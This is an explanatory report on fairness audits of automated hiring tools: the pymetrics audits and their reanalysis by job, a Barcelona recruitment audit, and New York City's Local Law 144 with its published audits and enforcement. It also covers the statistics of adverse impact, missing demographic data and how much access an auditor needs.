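- Did the way pymetrics filled in missing game results distort its fairness tests?

The answers were mostly reassuring. The code was correct, and the models did not use race or sex. When the auditors fed in data designed to produce a biased model, the code either corrected the bias or found no model that passed. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Players from some racial groups had more missing results than others, but filling the gaps in other ways did not change whether the model passed.

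The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not study whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. At the company's request, their fuller published account, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits the section on how pymetrics trains its models.

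The most important limit was that pymetrics tested its models on past players rather than on the people applying for each job. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a sample of typically more than 10,000 players from its database, with equal numbers from each protected group. It tested every model separately, so it did not average results across jobs. But the applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from the balanced sample, so a model that passes the test can still fail with those applicants.

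Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They took some comfort from pymetrics's statement that it retested its models on real applicants every year and replaced those that failed, but they did not check those yearly tests as part of the audit. They confirmed that the company ran a sensible test before release, which is useful to know, but an employer who read only that pymetrics had "passed" could easily think real applicants were being treated equally.

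### One job at a time

Bommasani and colleagues had the results the auditors lacked, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. One of them, Sarah Bana, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, partly because it had published audits.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, they got much the same result as the company. The tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They then tested each job separately. They argue that the federal guidelines require this, because the guidelines are meant to determine whether a particular employer discriminates. New York City's rules for bias audits appear to allow pooling. The researchers counted a job as having adverse impact on a group only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test.

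| Group | Pooled pass rate | Jobs tested | Jobs with adverse impact | Same, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The study's headline figure is that 10.6% of positions (82 of 772) had adverse impact on Black applicants. The study included only the 772 positions, out of 1,746, in which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The figure is corrected for multiple tests and would be 17.6% without the correction.

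Black people sent 25.87% of their applications (39,986) to the 82 jobs, so this figure uses the correction too. It is a share of applications, but it is easy to misread as a share of people. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such jobs, but the share of applicants was 30.7%.

The researchers calculated that 11,513 more of those 39,986 applications would have received a recommendation if Black applicants had passed at the same rate as the most selected group in the same job. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with the pooled gap of 6 points between Black and White applicants. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tool produced these results.

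Bana explained the discrepancy to Dunham with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs, and said this was roughly the pattern in the results. The table only partly supports this. If such reversals were common, many jobs would show adverse impact on White applicants, but only four do. There was some milder offsetting, however. With the 11,513 extra recommendations, the pooled Black pass rate would have been about 60%, slightly above the White rate. So in the other jobs, Black applicants either did slightly better than White applicants or tended to apply where the tool passed a larger share of applicants.

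Sorting the jobs by occupation still hid disparities in single jobs. In computing and mathematics, for example, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 jobs tested showed adverse impact even after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only field whose combined ratios fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

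Women as a whole fared much better. The researchers found adverse impact on them in 17 jobs, which received 0.56% of women's applications. But 44% of Black women's applications went to jobs with adverse impact on Black women. The Northeastern auditors had agreed not to look at combinations of race and gender. The 44% is not quite comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants, because Black women's pass rate was compared with the highest rate among a larger number of groups. With more groups, it is more likely that one has an unusually high pass rate, partly by luck, which lowers the ratio for every other group.

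The same effect probably makes the other ratios slightly too low. White applicants had the highest pooled pass rate, but their average ratio was 0.96 rather than 1 because another group had the highest pass rate in many jobs.

A bigger worry is that 60% of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the people affected, because they couldn't count those whose race was unknown or test jobs with too few answers. That is reasonable, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who answered differ from those who didn't. Wilson and colleagues describe a somewhat reassuring internal pymetrics study, which compared the company's survey with the records of four clients and found that people's willingness to state their race or sex was similar across groups.

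The tool was also used around the world. Only about a third of the applicants with a recorded country were in the United States, and the most common city was London. The study measures "adverse impact" by an American standard, but American law may not apply to some of the jobs.

None of this does much to defend pymetrics, and its owner, Harver, has not defended it in public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver did not respond to a request for comment. The data agreement gave the company 30 days to review a draft but no veto, and the company could demand the removal of only confidential information. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper record its efforts.

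The yearly tests on real applicants presumably either missed many of the 82 jobs or caught them only after the tool had turned people away.

### False alarms

Hundreds of tests will turn up some disparities by chance. Even if a tool treats everyone alike, a z-test will show a significant difference against a given group about one time in forty, which makes about 19 false alarms across 772 jobs. The rate is one in twenty if differences in the group's favour also count.

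The 136 jobs with adverse impact on Black applicants are far too many to be explained by chance. For White applicants, chance alone would produce adverse impact in about 22 of 877 jobs, and the researchers found it in 17. The White results are therefore a useful benchmark for roughly how many jobs the method flags when there is little adverse impact.

To remove most of the false alarms, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the tool treats both groups alike. The procedure ranks the $m$ tests from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

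$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It then accepts every result up to that rank. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms, or about 4 of the 82 jobs. With 772 tests and 82 accepted results, the p-value limit is about 0.005, so z has to reach about 2.8 instead of 1.96. The finance job in the worked example, with a z of 2.9, would only just qualify.

The correction reduces false alarms but also misses more real disparities. A typical pymetrics job had about 2,400 applicants, of whom perhaps 340 were known to be White and 86 to be Black. If the tool passes 58% of the White applicants, the Black pass rate has to fall to about 41%, a ratio of 0.71, before z reaches 2.8. The test would probably miss a job with a true ratio of 0.75, as well as many smaller jobs with lower ratios. Some of the 54 jobs that the correction removed were therefore probably unfair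 to Black applicants.

Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many of a vendor's jobs have a problem should correct. An employer that tests only the job it is filling has run one test, so it has nothing to correct for. The researchers think the uncorrected results may matter just as much for law enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate. But if an agency picks the worst-looking of 772 jobs, chance may be part of the reason that job looks so bad.

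A hostile auditor can exploit luck just as a vendor can. Someone who tests a perfectly even-handed tool on 20 separate subgroups, each at the usual 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" disparity. Publishing only that result is as misleading as a vendor publishing only its best quarter. The remedy, as with vendors, is to name the groups in advance and report every test. Testing the same job again on the next year's applicants also helps, because a fluke is unlikely to recur.

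### One person, many jobs

But testing jobs one at a time cannot show what happens to a person who applies for several. The pymetrics records could show this because every applicant had an identification number.

Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation. If each job had independently turned away 41.8% of its applicants, which was the tool's average, about 3% would have received none. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten jobs, 4% (about 21 people) received none, whereas chance alone would have left almost nobody without one. That group is small, but the pattern held for every number of applications the researchers examined.

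The most likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's stored results, so ten employers were in effect judging the same performance. In a few cases they also used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer.

They then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant would have to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 jobs if the models' decisions were independent.

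It is harder to say whether repeated rejection is unfair, because a good test should also reject someone ten times if they would do badly in all ten jobs. The researchers had no measure of how well people would have done the work, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. The finding of adverse impact does not depend on such a measure.

### A clean total in Barcelona

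Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, review the profiles it returns and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited this process using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. But in jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 1.01 in jobs that paid less and 0.83 in jobs that paid more. It was 0.76 in full-time jobs and 1.03 in part-time jobs.

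Galdón-Clavell's comparison sets overall parity in hiring against disparities in shortlisting among jobs split by salary, so it only partly supports the claim that overall parity masks disparities underneath. The overall shortlisting figures also showed a gap between men and women, of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. Someone who had looked at those figures would have noticed a problem without splitting the jobs by salary.

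The hiring figure is also the weaker of the two, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist. The ratio of 0.786 is an average over five years in which the overall gap shrank a great deal, so it may be a poor guide to how the agency treated women by the end.

The audit also risks false alarms, because it tests sectors, salaries, working hours, ages, education and origins without reporting a correction for the number of tests. The main salary and working-hours results (p < 0.001) would probably remain significant after a correction. However, the same candidate can appear in many records, and the standard test treats each record as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Gender is missing from 24% of the records. The lowest shortlisting ratio, 0.295 for non-binary candidates compared with men, rests on 285 records and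 about ten shortlistings, and the paper rightly calls it indicative.

Galdón-Clavell runs an auditing firm, Eticas.ai, which could profit from the paper's recommendation to monitor hiring systems continuously, possibly with help from outside evaluators. A European Union research project funded the audit, and the paper acknowledges most of its weaknesses, including that it cannot show what caused the disparities.

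One reason for that inability is that TalentClue did not tell the auditor, or even Barcelona Activa, how its platform matches and ranks people or whether it had ever tested the results for fairness. The platform also lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of the filters and keywords its analysts used. If the agency wanted to close the gap in mid-salary jobs, it would not know whether to retrain its staff or replace the software.

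## What New York City's compulsory bias audits show

If vendors and employers keep bad results to themselves, a government can order them to publish. New York City was the first to try this. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that wrote the rules for applying the law, has been responsible for enforcing them since July 2023.

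*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of people who work on these audits, describes the reasoning behind the law. Job seekers would make better choices about where to apply if they could see how a tool treats people like them, and employers worried about their reputation would push for fairer tools. This can work only if the audits are easy to find and their figures are meaningful.

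### Which tools count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The agency's rules narrow that phrase, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

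Suppose our applicant's employer ranks people by a weighted sum of their game score, their CV and a phone call. If the weights are 34%, 33% and 33%, the game score counts for more than either of the others, and the employer needs an audit. If the game score and the CV swap weights, the employer doesn't need one, though the software is the same and the ranking would hardly change. Many employers have probably never written down weights, so whether they need an audit depends on how a manager describes her decisions.

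The employer makes that judgment itself, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge it. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and found that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Interviewees who knew how the law came about said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

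For the rules to cover a tool, a computer must also have at least partly chosen the inputs and how much weight each one gets. If a programmer sets all the weights by hand, the tool is exempt, even if, as Groves and colleagues point out, the programmer deliberately picks discriminatory weights.

### What the auditor computes

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 ratios. Age and disability are not included.

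Some tools give a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. An employer with 2,400 applicants is unlikely to interview half of them.

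Using the median as the cutoff can make a tool look considerably fairer than it is in practice. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women then score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers, it selects about 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.64.

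An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible for small groups, because one person's result can change the ratio a lot. In a sample audit that the city printed in its rules, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would have made it 0.90. But because the limit is a percentage, it can also exclude large groups. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 falls under the limit, even though it is large enough for a reliable ratio. The employer must still post the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted group, so a reader can work out the ratio.

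Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Another sample audit in the rules covers a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer with such results could post them and keep using the tool without breaking the law. Under the city's guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and lawyers for rejected applicants can read the posted results.

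### What the employer must post

The summary on the employer's website must give the audit's date, the source of its data, the number of applicants, and the rate and ratio for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and when the employer began using the tool, but it doesn't have to name the job.

The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them, and tell them which qualities the tool will assess. A notice on its website's jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

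The city keeps no public register of audits, so anyone who wants to read them has to search employers' websites one by one.

### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audit reports and notices in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

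Even that 5% may be too high, because the researchers sampled from a pool to which they had added employers already known to have published an audit. Most of the others in the pool hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so the study provides little evidence about shops and warehouses. But the students also missed some audits. When the researchers emailed employers to check, 26 replied and two more audits turned up. Few applicants will find an audit that trained searchers can miss after half an hour.

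Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report on its site may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere obscure, or may have an audit and have chosen not to post it. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, but outsiders can't tell from the website which one applies. The public can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

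Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is lawful and meant it had nothing to post. One employer in the study posted an audit under a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Like a vendor with a bad result, an employer with a bad audit can publish nothing and be mistaken for one that has no tool to audit. The law was supposed to make a failure to publish suspicious, but because of its scope test, any employer without a published audit may simply have no tool that the law covers.

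Not publishing an audit can also be cheaper. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case in which the audit serves as evidence could cost far more. Several auditing firms told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. At least one employer had posted a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then taken it down before the students began their search. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

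In the reports the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. If they are right, the published audits are skewed towards tools with better results. Wright and colleagues think this is likely but acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

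### Getting data out of the vendor

An employer that wants an audit may have trouble getting one, because the law binds the employer but the vendor often controls the data. In the second half of 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of them from firms that offer audits or related services. One described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said their firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Two others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had kept data from them.

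One interviewee said that some clients were "frugal" with their data and gave full access only after the first results pointed to a problem. An auditor whose first results look fine may never see the rest. Another interviewee described clients who did not record ethnicity or gender and concluded from this that their tools could not be biased.

The city's rules specify little about which applicants' records to use. One interviewee said that a firm acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees denied doing this, but a reader of a published audit could not check. Sixteen people are a small sample, and auditors have a commercial interest in wider access. But the interviewees' complaints about vendors are specific, and in light of them pymetrics's willingness to hand over its records looks unusual.

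### What 116 audits contain

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 audit reports after searching for hundreds of hours over 18 months. The reports came from 31 organisations and contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That figure is a share of audits, whereas Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found that nine of 386 (2.3%) were below 0.8. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being that low, independently of the others, an audit with all 23 ratios would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one. The later collection still looks somewhat worse.

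One low ratio also doesn't show that a tool is unfair, because many of the groups are small. All the low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not for men or women as a whole. Gerchick and colleagues also analyzed the results by set, counting an audit's figures by sex, by race and by both as three sets. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was below four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

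A bigger difficulty is finding out whom the figures describe. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning results from real applicants. The rules let an auditor pool these results from many employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling can hide a single employer's results. Suppose that other employers contribute 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and half of each pass. Our applicant's employer adds 100 men, of whom 60 pass, and 100 women, of whom 30 pass. Its own impact ratio is 0.50, but it may post the pooled ratio, which is 0.99. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job either, which is a serious gap because pymetrics's results varied so much from one job to the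 next.

Some employers' reports contained the same numbers. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group had conducted all the audits with such duplicates. There would be an innocent explanation if the employers' data had been pooled, but the reports did not make clear whether it had.

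Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules permit when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rules don't define this phrase, and strictly speaking only a result can be statistically significant. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data used in the remaining 9%.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. At least one audit used a random number generator to score fake applicants. Random scores will give a ratio near 1 even if the real tool rejects every woman. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that rated the tool green, yellow or red on each measure, and every rating was green.

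Many audits also contained calculation errors. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Their auditors had compared groups with something other than the most selected group. Suppose three groups pass at rates of 60%, 50% and 42%. The lowest group's ratio should be 0.70, but comparing it with the middle group gives 0.84, which appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. In some other audits, the stated selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

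Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using their tools. A few of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Some new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy.

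One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes even though data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

### What missing answers can hide

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for more than half of applicants in several. The law requires auditors to count these applicants but leave them out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing information could change the results.

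Suppose that the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, that $x$ other applicants didn't state their group, and that the most selected group has a selection rate of $r$. If all $x$ belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected every one of them, the group's ratio would be as low as it could be. If it selected every one, the ratio would be as high as it could be:

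$$\frac{s}{(n+x)\,r} \;\le\; \text{impact ratio} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{(n+x)\,r}$$

Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, another 50 applicants gave no race, and the top group's selection rate is 0.6. The audit reports a ratio of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If all 50 applicants of unknown race were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 50/150, the lowest possible, and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 100/150, the highest possible, and the ratio would be 1.11, which would make Black applicants the most selected group.

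The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios the researchers could test this way. The assumption that everyone who didn't answer belongs to one group is extreme, and Gerchick and colleagues say it is unlikely to hold in practice. Under a milder assumption, that these people divide among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share of lower bounds below 0.8 fell to 28%. The researchers doubt that assumption too, because willingness to answer probably differs between groups.

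In the example, if a fifth of the applicants who gave their race are Black, the milder assumption is that 10 of the 50 applicants of unknown race are also Black. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.91. This range is still cautious because it allows for the possibility that the tool rejected all ten.

Auditors could learn more with little extra effort, because the employer or vendor normally knows which of the 50 people who gave no race the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this, though the law does not require it. Suppose the tool selected 25 of the 50. In the worst case, all 25 it rejected were Black and none of the 25 it selected were, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 50/125. In the best case, the reverse is true and the rate is 75/125.

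| Assumption about the 50 applicants of unknown race | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black, and the tool may have selected any number | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| A fifth are Black, and the tool may have selected any number | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Any number are Black, and the tool selected 25 of the 50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All these ranges are calculated with the top group's rate fixed at 0.6. Some of the unknown applicants may belong to that group, so the true ranges could be slightly different.

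The bounds become too wide to be useful when much more data is missing. If 60% of applicants did not give their race, as in the pymetrics records, the example would have 750 unknown applicants alongside the 500 known ones, and the bounds under the extreme assumption would run from 0.10 to 1.57.

### Guessing race from a name and address

Groves and colleagues report that the city's rules forbid filling in missing demographic data by inference, but interviewees said it still happens, often based on applicants' names alone. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is split about evenly. That assumption doesn't show how many women the tool selected. If someone then divides the applicants into two halves at random, both halves will pass at about the same rate, and the ratio of those rates will be close to 1 however the tool treats women.

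A more careful method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines an applicant's surname with their home address. It starts from census tables of how people with each surname describe their race, then adjusts for where people of each race live. For an applicant with surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$, the probability of belonging to race $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

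where the sum on the bottom runs over all races. Suppose 60% of the people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one. An auditor who labels everyone like her as Black will be wrong about one in three.

The method assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to neighbourhoods, which is only roughly true. It tends to be poor at telling Black and White Americans apart because they share many surnames. For them it relies mostly on the address, which helps little in a racially mixed neighbourhood. It also tends to classify a Filipino applicant called Santos as Hispanic, and it can misclassify a woman who took the surname of a husband of another race.

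Wrong labels usually make a tool look fairer than it is, because they mix the groups. Suppose a tool passes 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. An auditor who mislabels a random fifth of each group will calculate pass rates of 56.4% for "White" and 45.6% for "Black" applicants. The ratio rises to 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. The auditor could instead count the woman above as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a White one. This avoids a false label, but it still mixes the two groups' results.

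The auditor can also overstate the gap, because the method is most confident about Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If the tool marks people down for something more common there, such as a long commute, these applicants will do worse than other Black applicants. Without some applicants whose race is known, the auditor can't tell which error is larger. The city therefore has a decent reason to forbid guessing applicants' race, but auditors will still be missing that data unless employers can persuade more applicants to provide it.

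### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's information line, never got through to the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

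The agency had also reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge the audits.

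These 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so they had all made some effort to comply. Neither review could show how many of the employers that had not published an audit were breaking the law.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mostly on complaints. But it could expect few complaints even if many employers were breaking the law, because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, and a complaint made by phone would probably be misrouted.

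Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group and so have an interest in employers taking the law seriously, report that the agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits with the technology office's help, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

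Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The text of the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation and does not mention needing a complaint first. That seems to support the Comptroller's reading, though the right to sue is of limited use if the city has no way to discover violations.

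In 2026, the agency got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations that rely on data. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises them to inventory their automated hiring tools, but much of the activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine said the city's approach to AI would emphasise enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees.

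None of these changes alters the scope test or adds a pass mark. A larger staff could better check the audits that employers post. But to find employers that failed to post a required audit, the agency would have to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, which it refused to do in 2025.

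## What an auditor can measure from outputs alone

The evidence from hiring doesn't support very well the common explanation that audits are weak because auditors can't see inside the algorithm. The Northeastern auditors read pymetrics's source code and passed the tool, while the researchers who later found adverse impact in 82 jobs mainly counted whom the tool had recommended. Seeing the model's weights also wouldn't have fixed the missing answers, pooled data and arithmetic errors in New York's published audits.

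### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. They add that a poor audit can do harm, because regulators and the public may trust the system and stop scrutinizing it.

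Much of their evidence concerns rare failures, such as inputs crafted to make a system go wrong, or tricks that get past a chatbot's safeguards. The weights help a lot with these, because an auditor can use them to calculate which change to an input would do the most damage. Hiring tools can have rare failures too. Suppose a tool rejects everyone who attended one small women's college, and one applicant in 1,000 went there. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has a 37% chance of including nobody from the college, and the rejections would hardly change the overall gap between men and women. An auditor who only wants to measure that overall gap has a much easier task, because averages are easier to find than worst cases.

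*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines how little access an auditor needs. It considers access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights. A company can get very different models from the same data or the same procedure, so none of these is enough to show how the finished model treats people. To learn that, an auditor has to test the finished model, and the way that requires the least access is to give it inputs and examine its outputs.

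They therefore call black-box access the necessary minimum, and agree that it is sometimes too little, such as when a court wants to know what the developer intended. They doubt that an auditor needs more for New York's Local Law 144, as long as she knows what the applicants are like, because the law concerns outcomes and she can estimate rates by simple sampling. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly address different kinds of audit.

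Companies object to inside access on grounds of trade secrets and privacy, and some laws support these objections. Under California's privacy act, for example, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. To guard against leaks, they propose that auditors work on the company's premises or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. They suspect that companies also object because inside access could expose poor performance and lead to legal liability.

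### A difference of two averages

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants the tool passes, and the selection gap is the difference between two groups' rates. To estimate the gap, an auditor needs the tool's outputs and each applicant's group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that she doesn't need to know how the tool reached its decisions, or even which applicants could have done the job.

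Her estimate will still be a little off, because a different 100 men would have had a slightly different pass rate. If the true selection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and she tests $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

About 95% of the time, an auditor's estimate of the gap in pass rates lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. Suppose the tool's true pass rates are 50% for men and 45% for women. With 100 people of each sex, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the 5-point gap could look like 18 points, or like 8 points in the women's favour. With 1,000 of each the margin is 4.4 points, and with 10,000 of each it is 1.4. Reading the model's weights would not narrow the margin, because the uncertainty comes from which people are in the sample, and the weights contain no information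 about who applies.

How many people does she need to tell a 5-point gap from none? Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\left(\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{w}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{1-w}\right)$$

$d$ is the gap and $w$ is the share of the sample from the first group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50% and 45%, with equal numbers of men and women, she needs about 3,100 people. With only 100 of each, she would detect the gap about 11% of the time.

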